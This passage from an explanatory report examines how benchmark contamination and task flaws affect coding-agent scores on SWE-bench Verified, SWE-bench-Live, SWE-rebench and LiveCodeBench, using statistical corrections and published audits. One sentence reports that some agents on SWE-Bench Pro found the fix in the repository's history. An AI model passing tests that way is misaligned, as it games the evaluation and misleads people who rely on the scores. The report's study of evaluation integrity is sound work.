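Most of these changes help recent models, which plan longer and call tools natively. The changes make current scores fairer, but they account for part of a year-to-year rise on the leaderboard. Score drops from 2025 and 2026 also can't be compared directly unless the team reruns both task sets under the new rules.

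### When the command format is the obstacle

In the text mode of SWE-rebench, the model has to write its reasoning and then a single command inside a specially marked block. Two blocks in one reply produce an error. With native tool calls, the model instead emits a structured request with named arguments, which the developer's interface passes to the tool. A model whose reinforcement learning used only native calls has practised them thousands of times and may never have practised the text format.

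Badertdinov and colleagues expected Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to do well because it writes good code, but it could not keep to the required format. It invented the environment's replies or got stuck in loops of formatting errors, and it resolved fewer than 5% of the tasks in either set. The SWE-bench team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, since version 1 reads commands out of the model's text and version 2 uses tool calls.

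An unfamiliar format can widen or narrow the drop, depending on which scores the researcher compares. Suppose a model resolves 60% of old tasks and 45% of fresh ones with the tools it knows, and an unfamiliar format makes a third of its successful attempts fail. In a harness that uses that format, it scores 40% and 30%, so the drop shrinks from 15 points to 10. If the researcher instead takes the old score from the developer's harness and the fresh score from the unfamiliar one, the drop is 30 points. Half of that is due to the format and is not evidence that the model had seen the old tasks.

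The tool mode that SWE-rebench added in June 2025 removes part of the problem, but the model still has to use the benchmark's own commands for opening, scrolling and editing files. These differ from the editing tools that Anthropic and OpenAI provide for their models. Epoch AI instead offers an Anthropic-style editor and an OpenAI-style patch tool alongside the command line, because other developers often adopt these tools.

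The CAIS results fit this explanation, because GPT models did consistently better in OpenAI's own agent. Training inside a harness raises scores, but this differs from inflation on a benchmark's tasks because a customer who uses Codex gets the benefit on new work too. A researcher can separate the two effects by running both task sets in both harnesses. A drop of similar size in both harnesses is unlikely to come from the format, while a drop that appears only when the harness changes along with the tasks is a harness effect.

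### Epoch AI's upgrade of February 2026

Epoch AI's upgrade is a natural experiment on a nearly fixed set of tasks, and the models Epoch AI re-ran scored significantly higher afterwards. In version 2.0.0, released on 12 February, the model works in a simple loop and sees its remaining token budget after each turn. It has to submit its current work if it exceeds 2 million tokens of new text or 20 million tokens re-read from earlier in the conversation. Epoch AI says it has seen models reach these limits only when something went wrong, such as an endless loop.

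Epoch AI's page gives no before-and-after figures, so the size of the jump is unknown. Its chart now omits the older results by default.

The available figures compare Epoch AI's scores with developers' scores instead. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post that appears to be largely machine-written, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% on Epoch AI's harness, against OpenAI's figure of 76.3%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 74% on Epoch AI's harness. The source is weak, but the numbers are plausible because Vals AI, using a different harness and all 500 tasks, has GPT-5.1 at 69.8% and GPT-5.2 at 75.8%. The two outside evaluators agree to within 2 points, and both put GPT-5.1 at least 6 points below OpenAI's figure. The same post lists the removal of unstable tasks among the changes. Even if that is right, the removal can explain very little of the improvement, because excluding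 the 16 tasks barely changes a score.

If the Verified score was measured before a harness upgrade and the fresh score after it, the old score is too low and the drop looks smaller than it is. Researchers need to record the harness version with every score.

### Two kinds of noise

Scores would still vary if every condition matched. Part of the variation is run-to-run noise, which arises because an agent takes different actions each time it attempts a task. The rest arises because the benchmark includes only some of the tasks it could have included, and another selection from the same period would have been a little easier or harder.

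In SWE-rebench's February 2026 batch, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the 57 tasks in all five runs and 17 in none, so its results varied between runs on only 6. It solved 65.3% of the tasks on average, with a standard error of 0.66 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 24 tasks in every run and 15 in none, so its results varied on 18, and its standard error was 1.45 points.

These small figures after the "±" sign describe how much the average would move if the team ran the same model on the same 57 tasks again. They do not cover the choice of tasks. For a resolved rate p on n tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). With 65.3% and 57 tasks, it is about 6 points, nine times the published figure. Running each task a hundred times would reduce the run-to-run variation but leave the 6 points almost unchanged, and only adding tasks would reduce them.

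(The formula is exact for a single run, where it already includes both kinds of noise. After five runs it overstates the uncertainty slightly.)

### The standard error of a drop

The size of the fresh set usually determines how large a drop must be for a researcher to detect it. For example, a model might resolve 80% of the 500 Verified tasks and 50% of 110 fresh ones, the number in the spring 2026 batch that AI-Radar describes.

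- Old tasks: √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points.
- Fresh tasks: √(0.50 × 0.50 / 110) = 0.048, or 4.8 points.
- Difference: √(1.8² + 4.8²) ≈ 5.1 points.

The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the 30-point drop is somewhere between 20 and 40 points, well above zero. With task sets of this size, a drop of less than about 10 points can't be distinguished from no drop.

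Nearly nine tenths of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the 110 fresh tasks, so measuring Verified more precisely would hardly help. The researcher would need about 615 fresh tasks to tell a drop from 80% to 75% apart from chance. The full SWE-rebench leaderboard set of 860 is large enough, but many of its tasks are from 2025 and are no longer fresh for a model released this year.

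By this calculation, most of the apparent drops in the 2025 results of Badertdinov and colleagues could be chance. The published percentages fit a batch of 105 fresh tasks. With a batch of that size, the two DeepSeek-V3 releases clearly did worse on the fresh tasks, with drops of 18.4 and 13.3 points and standard errors of about 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B, with a drop of 6.9 points, is borderline. The drops of the other four models, between 1.7 and 3.8 points, could all be chance.

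The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which they are not on Verified. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 231 Django tasks and 75 SymPy tasks among the 500, so 61% of the benchmark comes from two projects. A model that handles Django unusually well has an advantage on all 231 Django tasks. When the Verified score is used to measure ability on Python projects in general, its uncertainty is therefore larger than 1.8 points. Hardware differences add to this uncertainty, so Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the set-ups match.

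Whether Claude Opus 4.6's drop on fresh tasks looks like noise depends on which Verified score is used. The model scored 65.3% on the February batch. The SWE-bench team's run in mini-SWE-agent, which Willison reports, gave it 75.6% on Verified. That is a drop of 10 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With Anthropic's Verified score of 81.42%, the drop is 16 points, or about 2.5 standard errors, which most researchers would call a real effect. Neither Verified score comes from the SWE-rebench harness.

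## Allowing for differences in difficulty and task quality

Even when the same harness runs two large task sets, the fresh tasks may be harder than the old ones, or more of them may be broken. The SWE-bench-Live experiment is a good example because Zhang and colleagues kept the set-up fixed and published several breakdowns of the result. They tried twelve combinations of agent and model on a 300-task sample, ran the best three on all 1,319 tasks, and then ran the winner, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the older SWE-bench Verified. The agent had at most 60 steps per task.

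The drop from 43.20% to 19.25% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance can't account for it. The cause must be some difference between the two sets of tasks, or in what the model already knew about them. Zhang and colleagues ran no other combination on Verified, so the experiment can't show whether a drop of this size was typical in 2025. (SWE-bench-Live has also grown since. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe 1,890 tasks from 223 repositories, and scores on that release need not match these.)

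### Projects, dates and sizes of fix

The agent resolved 22.96% of the tasks from the eight projects that also supplied SWE-bench, and 18.89% of the rest. These rates are approximate, since their weighted average is 19.56% rather than the published 19.25%. The 4-point difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. Even if every fresh task had come from those eight projects, the agent would have scored about 23%, and the drop would still have been 20 points.

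The 4 points may understate how much familiarity helps. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent did worse in larger projects, often resolving more than 20% of tasks in projects with under 100 files and 20,000 lines of code, but rarely more than 5% in projects with over 500 files. The SWE-bench projects average 744 files, yet the agent did better on them than on other projects. A few very large projects could be raising that average, and the familiar projects may also have had smaller fixes, so this is only weak evidence.

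The resolved rate showed no clear trend by date over the five quarters. It dipped slightly in the last quarter of 2024 and recovered in the first quarter of 2025. Each quarter has about 260 tasks, which gives its rate a standard error of roughly 2.4 points. A slow decline of a few points could therefore go unnoticed, but not one large enough to explain a 24-point drop.

The agent did much better on tasks with small fixes. It resolved 48% of tasks whose gold patch changed fewer than five lines in a single file, which is higher than its score on Verified as a whole. It resolved less than 10% of tasks whose gold patch touched three or more files, or more than 100 lines, and none of those whose patch touched seven or more files.

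Fixes in Verified are much smaller than fixes in the fresh set. Raykar (2025), on the blog of the software company nilenso, reports an average of 11 changed lines and a median of 4 for Verified, against 102.6 and 24 for SWE-bench-Live. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, also describe the benchmark as limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar repositories. The agent therefore faced a different mix of tasks in the two sets, and some of the drop would have appeared even if the model had never seen any of the tasks before.

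### Reweighting the fresh score

A researcher can estimate how much of a drop comes from the mix. The method is to sort both sets into the same groups, for example by size of fix, measure the resolved rate of the fresh tasks in each group, and average those rates in the old set's proportions:

reweighted fresh rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here wᵢ is the share of the old set's tasks that fall in group i, and rᵢ is the resolved rate on the fresh tasks in that group. The ordinary fresh score is the same sum with the fresh set's own shares as weights. Take an invented example with 200 fresh tasks:

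| Group | Share of old set | Share of fresh set | Resolved rate on fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fixes | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Long fixes | 20% | 60% | 10% |

The ordinary fresh score is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 22%, and the reweighted score is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34%. If the agent scored 45% on the old set of 500 tasks, its score dropped by 23 points. The larger share of longer fixes accounts for 12 of those points, and 11 remain after reweighting.

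Reweighting makes the score less precise. The standard error of the reweighted rate is √(Σ wᵢ²rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of fresh tasks in group i. In the example it is 4.4 points, compared with 2.9 for the ordinary score, because 80 short fixes now have most of the weight. The 23-point drop was more than six standard errors from zero, but the remaining 11-point drop is only a little over two.

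The published figures for SWE-bench-Live allow a rough adjustment for difficulty. The median fix in Verified changes four lines, so at least half of its tasks have fixes of fewer than five lines, and most of those presumably touch one file. The success rate on fresh tasks of that kind is 48%. Fixes in Verified average 11 lines overall, so the larger half must average about 20. The text of Zhang et al. gives no success rate for fixes of that size, but it should lie between the 48% for the smallest fixes and the under-10% for the largest.

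If we guess that the agent resolves 20% of the fresh fixes in the larger half, the reweighted fresh score is 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 20 = 34%. The size of the fixes would then explain about 15 of the 24 points. Guesses of 10% and 30% give scores of 29% and 39%, so fix size plausibly explains about 10 to 20 points. It would explain the whole gap only if the agent resolved 38% of the larger half. These are estimates from summary figures, and Raykar may count changed lines slightly differently from Zhang's team. The resolved rate on Verified for each size of fix would settle the matter, but Zhang and colleagues give only the overall rate.

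Reweighting by project is harder because Django would get nearly half of the weight, and SWE-bench-Live has no Django tasks from which to calculate a fresh rate. The closest available substitute is the 22.96% rate on the eight shared projects, which doesn't measure whether the agent is unusually good at Django.

A more serious problem is that reweighting by group can remove the effect being measured. Training can inflate a benchmark score by making a model familiar with particular projects, and reweighting by project removes that inflation from the drop. Reweighting by the size of the fix can also hide an effect of training. A model trained on thousands of environments with short fixes may have learnt to stop after one small edit. It would then do badly on long fixes because of its training, but reweighting by size would count that failure as ordinary difficulty. It therefore makes sense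 to report the drop with and without reweighting, and to say which source of inflation each reweighting leaves out.

Size is also a crude measure of difficulty, since a one-line fix may take a day to find. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) relates agents' success on 51,000 training tasks to properties of the patch, the repository and the issue text. It is, by its own account, the first large-scale attempt to do so. Until such work leads to agreed difficulty groups, two researchers can reweight the same scores using different groups and get different drops.

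### When some tasks are impossible

Human reviewers filtered Verified, while software filtered most of the fresh sets by checking that the human fix passes the tests. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) distinguishes two faults that this check misses. A task is underspecified if some necessary detail appears only in the human fix or the tests, and a test suite is inadequate if it doesn't properly verify a fix. Underspecified tasks make scores too low, and inadequate tests make them too high.

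Suppose that a share u of the fresh tasks is impossible for anyone who reads only the issue and the code, and that the agent solves the others at its true rate t. Its score is then (1 − u) × t. If 43.20% is the true rate, and the fresh tasks are otherwise as hard as Verified, the fresh score of 19.25% requires

1 − u = 19.25 / 43.20 = 0.446, so u ≈ 55%.

More than half of SWE-bench-Live's tasks would have to be impossible to explain the score drop. The original SWE-bench may have had a similarly high share. When OpenAI screened it in 2024, annotators flagged 38.3% of the sampled tasks for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. By the formula, GPT-4o's rise from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on Verified corresponds to u = 1 − 16/33.2, or 52%. Contamination is unlikely to have produced the difference, because Verified is a subset of SWE-bench and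 GPT-4o had the same chance to see both in training.

The same ratio implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 43.20% on Verified, would score about 21% on an unfiltered set. The model scored 19.25% on SWE-bench-Live. If SWE-bench-Live contains as many bad tasks as the original SWE-bench did, the lack of human filtering alone explains nearly the whole drop.

There are two reasons to doubt that it does. First, some of the original faults came from unreliable installation, which made tests fail whatever the agent wrote, and SWE-bench-Live's repeated test runs should catch many of those. Second, filtering made Verified easier as well as cleaner. OpenAI estimates that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 77.8% of the original tasks and for more than 90% of those in Verified.

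OpenAI tested how much that shift mattered by comparing scores within each band of estimated difficulty, which is the same idea as reweighting. If the filter had only removed hard tasks, the scores within each band would have stayed the same. They rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which suggests that the filter also removed impossible tasks. But OpenAI concedes that the filter was probably overzealous, and the scores support this. GPT-4o scored 16% overall and 33.2% on the remaining tasks, so it must have resolved around 8% of the removed ones.

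Larger fixes and bad tasks can also each explain part of the drop. If the reweighted fresh score is 34%, the unsolvable share needed to explain the rest of the drop falls from 55% to 1 − 34/43.20, or 21%. The lower and higher guesses for the larger fixes give 33% and 10%. Bad tasks are probably more common among the long fixes, because a big change has more unstated details for the tests to check, so the two corrections overlap somewhat.

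The formula predicts that impossible tasks lower every model's score by the same fraction. On a set where u is 55%, a model at 80% would fall to about 36%, and a model at 40% would fall to 18%. If models lose clearly different fractions on the same two sets, something other than impossible tasks must account for the difference.

### What the audits found

None of the main published audits covers SWE-bench-Live, but several cover related benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any faults they found. OpenAI judged 59.4% of the tasks faulty enough to be extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation (narrow tests), and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the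 description did not mention (wide tests). Another 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were those that gave o3 trouble. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. Either error rate changes the calculation for SWE-bench-Live, because it means the old score is also too low. If 16.4% of Verified is impossible, a score of 43.20% means a success rate of 51.7% on the solvable tasks, and 63% of the fresh tasks would have to be unsolvable for that alone to explain the drop.

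OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, published in July 2026, covered all 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked each task, its tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In a separate review, five engineers judged each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The audit's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. It could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

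The faults fell into four groups: tests that were too strict, prompts that left out requirements, misleading prompts, and tests that covered too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the prompt asked for one space and the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

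OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so checks by others are useful. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used a panel of language models to judge whether the tests demanded more than the task description stated. The panel flagged 117 Verified tasks and 258 Pro tasks, but missed 18 of the 75 Pro tasks already known to have this fault. Many of the flags are mild, and counting only the more serious ones leaves 39 tasks in Verified (8%) and 115 in Pro (16%). *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a full audit by one person, who found that 15–24% of Pro's cases can't be solved from the issue and the code.

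DeepSWE does better on one check of task quality and worse on another. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had a language model score each benchmark's tests from 0 to 100 and kept tasks whose tests scored at least 80, which left 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 461 of Pro's 731. *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of the 113 DeepSWE prompts as underspecified, meaning that the prompt omits a requirement and most models that pass the official tests skip it. Those models passed despite skipping the requirement. In the two cases that *TestJack* examines closely, DeepSWE's tests do not enforce the missing requirement, so the vague prompt does not lower the agent's score.

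| Task set | Source | What it counted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | OpenAI | Faulty tests or descriptions, among 138 often-failed tasks | 59.4% (16.4% of all 500) |
| Verified | Epoch AI | Errors, earlier estimate | 5–10% |
| Verified | *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | Tests that demand unstated details | 23% |
| Pro | OpenAI | Broken tasks | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Pro | *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | Tests that demand unstated details | 35% |
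| Pro | *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* | Unsolvable tasks | 15–24% |
| DeepSWE | *TestJack* | Underspecified prompts | 25.7% |

No audit in the table puts the share of bad tasks in a complete set close to 55%, and even the highest figure, 35%, includes many mild faults. Bad tasks alone therefore probably don't explain the whole SWE-bench-Live drop, unless its automatic pipeline did as badly as the original SWE-bench. Combined with the smaller fixes in Verified, however, a bad-task share of about 20% would be enough to explain it, and several audits of Pro reach that level. The 24-point drop is compatible with no inflation, and also with inflation of about 9 points if the fresh tasks are as sound as Verified's.

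A firmer answer requires auditing both the fresh and old task sets by the same rules, though a random sample of each is enough. If reviewers find 30 bad tasks in a sample of 100, the standard error of that share is 4.6 percentage points. Reviewing only the tasks that the agent failed would find faults that lowered its score but miss those that raised it.

### Tests that let wrong fixes through

Some faults raise scores, and they matter here because they may be more common in the old set. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests on patches that had passed and compared the results with those of the human fix. Some of the patches broke something elsewhere in the project, and counting them as failures lowered the resolved rates of the tools tested by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage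 points.

SWE-bench-Live appears to grade more strictly from the start. Zhang and colleagues describe running the repository's test suite, and each task has an average of 2,953 tests that passed before the fix and must still pass after it. If the grading is stricter, it accounts for a few points of the drop, and an agent that carelessly breaks other code would lose those points on the fresh set regardless of its training.

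Leaked solutions are mostly a past problem. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found 37 Verified tasks in which the issue or the discussion below it contained the solution. It then examined the successes of SWE-agent with GPT-4, an early combination. More than half looked suspicious because the answer had leaked or the tests were too weak to catch a wrong fix. Excluding them lowered the resolved rate on Verified from 22.4% to 10.0%.

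That is a large drop for a 2024 agent, but the 37 leaked tasks are only 7.4% of Verified. An agent that now resolves more than 80% of the benchmark would solve many of them without the leaks, so the leaks can add only a few points to its score. The leaks still matter when a researcher reuses drops measured in 2024.

### Why faulty tests favour a model that has seen the fix

Tests that are too strict lower some models' scores more than others. In a Verified task from the code checker pylint, the goal is to show type hints in generated diagrams. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the hidden tests import it by that name. A model that solves the problem correctly with a function of another name fails at the import, before any test runs. A model that has seen the fix is likely to use the right name.

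A task from the algebra library SymPy has the opposite problem. The original pull request fixed three issues in one function, but the task description covers only one of them. OpenAI saw models fix the described issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. Here, too, a model that knew the original change would have the information the description left out.

This adds a term to the formula. Suppose a share u of the tasks in both the old and fresh sets have a hidden requirement, and the model has learnt that requirement for a fraction k of those in the old set. If it scores t on the other tasks, its score is (1 − u) × t + u × k on the old set and (1 − u) × t on the fresh set, whose fixes it has never seen. The drop is u × k. With u = 16.4% and k = one half, for example, the drop is about 8 points, even though the two sets are equally difficult and equally faulty. A model that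 has seen none of the old fixes has k = 0, so its score does not drop.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and these account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark. In at least one of them, the Django task with the unstated parameter, its written reasoning drew on knowledge of Django's releases. In a separate OpenAI recall test, leading models reproduced parts of some tasks, so other models probably had similar advantages.

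Published scores support the same conclusion. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, nobody could score above 83.6% on Verified. *Vibe Coding* reports a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, which leaves only 25 failures. Even if all 25 were among the 82 faulty tasks, the model would have solved the other 57. Pro has a similar ceiling. OpenAI's agents flagged 27.4% of its tasks as broken. Subtracting the 4.1% whose tests were too lenient leaves roughly 23% that a fair solver should fail, for a maximum score of about 77%. The best models had nevertheless reached 80.3%.

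A capable model can pass such a test without memory of the task by guessing a likely function name from the conventions of the surrounding code. OpenAI admits that some models might arrive at `get_annotation` by intuition. On Pro, some agents found the fix in the repository's history. The auditors may also have called some hard tasks impossible. A high score on faulty tasks is therefore a reason to look for exposure, but it does not measure the amount of exposure.

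A researcher therefore shouldn't simply delete the faulty tasks and report the cleaner drop. Deleting them removes an unfair penalty from the fresh set, but it also removes the tasks in the old set on which prior knowledge helps most, and with them some of the evidence that training inflated the score. Reporting the drop with and without the faulty tasks shows how much of it depends on them. Outsiders can't yet do this with OpenAI's audits because, as Ganhotra points out, the company published its findings but not the labels for individual tasks.

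## Comparing scores before and after the knowledge cutoff within one suite

Much of the doubt about the SWE-bench-Live drop arises because two teams built the two task sets differently. A researcher can avoid that problem by using a single suite whose tasks span a long period, running the model on all of them, and comparing its resolved rates on tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff. If the model resolves 50% of the earlier tasks and 35% of the later ones, exposure to the earlier tasks may explain the gap.

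Tasks from before and after the cutoff passed the same filters and were installed and graded the same way, and the agent works in the same harness on both. So a drop in scores can't be the result of humans screening only one set.

Difficulty can still change from month to month. Different projects contribute tasks in different months, fixes are longer in some months, and the builders may change their rules, as the SWE-rebench team did when it began adding function names to some problem statements. Splitting the suite also leaves fewer tasks on each side of the cutoff.

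These benefits depend on the suite having one source. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in a row, groups success rates by the age of the issue. In the setting where agents did best, they fixed 65.9% of bugs reported more than four years before the model's release, 56.5% at two to four years, 53.2% at one to two years and 46.7% within the last year. This steady decline could be an effect of exposure, since older issues have been online for longer. It could also appear without any exposure if the newest issues come mostly from harder collections. ChainSWE combines several collections, and agents fixed 74.4% of the bugs from SWE-rebench but only 41.4% of those from SWE-bench-Live. All four age groups also predate the models' release, so none is certain to be free of exposure.

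### Models with other cutoffs as controls

Testing a second model with a different cutoff can show how much of a score drop comes from the tasks themselves. The best control is an older model whose training data ends before the first task in the suite. It can't have memorised any of the tasks, so if its score drops at the same date as the tested model's, the later tasks are probably harder. A newer model whose training data may include the whole suite is a weaker control, because it may have memorised old tasks better than recent ones.

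The method of subtracting the control's fall from the tested model's fall is called difference-in-differences:

inflation = (T₁ − T₂) − (C₁ − C₂)

Here T₁ and T₂ are the tested model's resolved rates before and after its cutoff, and C₁ and C₂ are the control's rates on the same two groups of tasks. Take an invented suite with 200 tasks in each group:

| Model | Before the tested model's cutoff | After it | Fall |
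|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Control | 30% | 26% | 4 points |

The estimated inflation is 10 − 4 = 6 points.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), which develops the method for testing models' forecasts of past events, gives the conditions for this to work. The control must not have seen any of the questions, and both models' scores must be weighted to the same mix of questions. The method also assumes that both scores would have changed by the same amount without any exposure. The control can be much weaker than the tested model, because a constant gap in ability cancels out in the subtraction.

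Nobody can fully check the condition about equal changes, because nobody knows what the tested model would have scored on the old tasks if it had never seen them. The condition may also be wrong for coding tasks. Impossible tasks, for instance, lower every model's score by the same fraction, not the same number of points. In the example, the control lost 13% of its score, and the same loss would take the tested model from 50% to about 43%. The inflation would then be about 3 points instead of 6.

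A partial check is to measure whether the tested model's lead changes over time on tasks newer than both models' cutoffs. If the lead shrinks by half a point a month on these tasks, and the two groups in the example are eight months apart on average, the trend alone would account for 4 of the 6 points.

The estimate is also noisy because it combines four noisy scores. With 200 tasks per group, its standard error in the invented example is up to 6.7 points, though somewhat less in practice because both models attempt the same tasks. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses a standard rule that a test detects an effect four times out of five only if the effect is at least 2.8 standard errors. The experiment in the example could therefore miss an inflation of 15 points.

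Suitable controls are also scarce. Among the 12 models and 11 benchmarks in the same paper, nine benchmarks had no model with a cutoff before their release. The only stable effect came from comparing exposed and clean models of similar ability on a benchmark released in the middle of the range of cutoffs. That effect was about seven standard errors from zero.

Suites often have no tasks from after the newest models' cutoffs. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) could not make the comparison for the Claude Opus and Grok models it tested, because their training data runs through June 2026 and the suite has no later fixes. It also could not make the comparison for GLM, which has no documented cutoff. For the other models, the paper compares only combinations of project and bug type that occur in every period. Some of the trends reversed when it also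 required at least two cases of each combination in every period.

*PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that agents find with the bugs that maintainers fixed, covers a period that includes all seven published cutoffs among its models. It tested whether agents favoured bugs with earlier or later fixes and found no evidence that they did. However, the cutoff of Gemini 3.5 Flash falls in the first month of that period, so the model could remember very few of the bugs.

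### LiveCodeBench and its successor

Contest problems suit this design because each has an exact date. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from AtCoder (267), LeetCode (235) and Codeforces (9) contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. Their software copied each problem's text, contest date, and any public tests and solutions. LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so the team had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate test inputs.

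The benchmark's results cover 52 models, with ten answers from each model per problem. Users can select any range of dates and see the scores on problems from that range only. For a fair comparison, the range should start at the model's cutoff, or at its release if the developer gives no cutoff.

Three developers' models did clearly worse on later problems:

- DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, just before its release. The base version, which has had no training to follow instructions, went from about 60% on the May problems to about 0% on those from September.
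- GPT-4o fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, and its stated cutoff is the end of October.
- Codestral, from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024, its approximate cutoff, and 28.3% on those since February.

Harder contests would have lowered every model's score in the same months, but these models' scores fell at different times, each close to the model's own cutoff. GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable fall. GPT-4-Turbo is a control because its April 2023 cutoff precedes every problem in the set. AtCoder scores are another control because they stayed fairly stable from month to month, except possibly in May and June. Jain and colleagues conclude that the DeepSeek models, including the base versions, were probably trained on LeetCode problems.

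The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so a single month's score has a standard error of roughly 10 points, but an error of that size can't explain a fall from 60% to zero. Codestral's fall of 8 points is less convincing, particularly because the paper gives no figures for a control model over the same two periods.

These results are from 2024, and the original benchmark is no longer much use for testing new models. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) page listed Claude Fable 5.1 in first place with 90.52%, and the company has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores are so close to the maximum. The problems in the 2024 paper also predate the cutoffs of current models, so the paper has no post-cutoff problems for comparison.

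In June 2025, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) released *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a harder successor with 584 problems collected up to 25 April 2025 from Codeforces and international contests for university and school students. They copied each problem during the contest, before anyone had posted a solution or discussion online. They left out LeetCode, which they considered easier and especially prone to contamination.

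OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, had the best results in the original paper, solving 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Zheng and colleagues note that the model came out after they had collected the problems, so the dates alone can't rule out contamination.

The benchmark also rates each model on the Elo scale that Codeforces uses for human contestants. This rating compares the model with people who attempted the same problems, so it controls well for difficulty. When a contest is harder, the humans do worse too, so the model's rating should stay about the same. A rating that fell just after a model's cutoff would be better evidence of memorised answers than a fall in the share of problems solved.

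In 2025 o4-mini was rated 2116. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page, an aggregator and therefore a weaker source, now lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887, Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and GPT-5 at 2176. These ratings show how much models have improved at contests, but one overall rating per model can't show whether its performance drops on problems published after its knowledge cutoff.

DeepSeek's score drop on LeetCode is good evidence that the model had seen LeetCode problems. But contest problems are not agent tasks, so the drop is not evidence about whether the model was trained on software-repair environments.

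### SWE-rebench in January and in spring 2025

For agent tasks, Badertdinov and colleagues compared scores on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025 with scores on those from March and April. They tested 11 models and ran two of them, both Qwen3 models, with thinking mode on and off, which gave 13 entries.

| Model | January | March–April | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1* | 31.1% | 26.7% | −4.4 |
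| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025* | 21.7% | 21.3% | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 19.1% | 21.9% | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off* | 15.2% | 16.6% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on* | 13.7% | 12.2% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off* | 13.2% | 13.7% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on* | 11.8% | 11.2% | −0.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick* | 8.5% | 12.2% | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.2% | 9.3% | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.2% | 11.2% | +3.0 |
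| Llama 4 Scout* | 5.0% | 5.3% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B* | 4.3% | 4.8% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2.7% | 3.2% | +0.5 |

The asterisk marks models released after 1 March 2025, which could have trained on the January tasks. The split therefore follows release dates instead of knowledge cutoffs. Scores rose for nine of the 13 entries, and Badertdinov and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as the only model whose performance noticeably declined.

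The four models without an asterisk can serve as controls, since they came out in 2024, before any of the tasks. All four scored higher on the spring tasks, by 1.9 points on average, which suggests that those tasks were slightly easier. The nine entries with an asterisk stayed level on average, so these later models did about 2 points worse than expected from the controls. Contamination would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is far too small to rely on.

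GPT-4.1's fall is more than three times the run-to-run error that Badertdinov and colleagues report, so rerunning the same tasks would probably not remove it. But the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than rerunning does. The published percentages are consistent with 117 tasks in January and 105 in spring, which gives GPT-4.1's fall a standard error of about 6 points. With the December DeepSeek-V3 as the control, the estimated inflation is 4.4 + 2.8 = 7.2 points, with a standard error of up to 8. A fall of this size could easily be chance, and an experiment with this many tasks would usually miss a real fall of 10 points.

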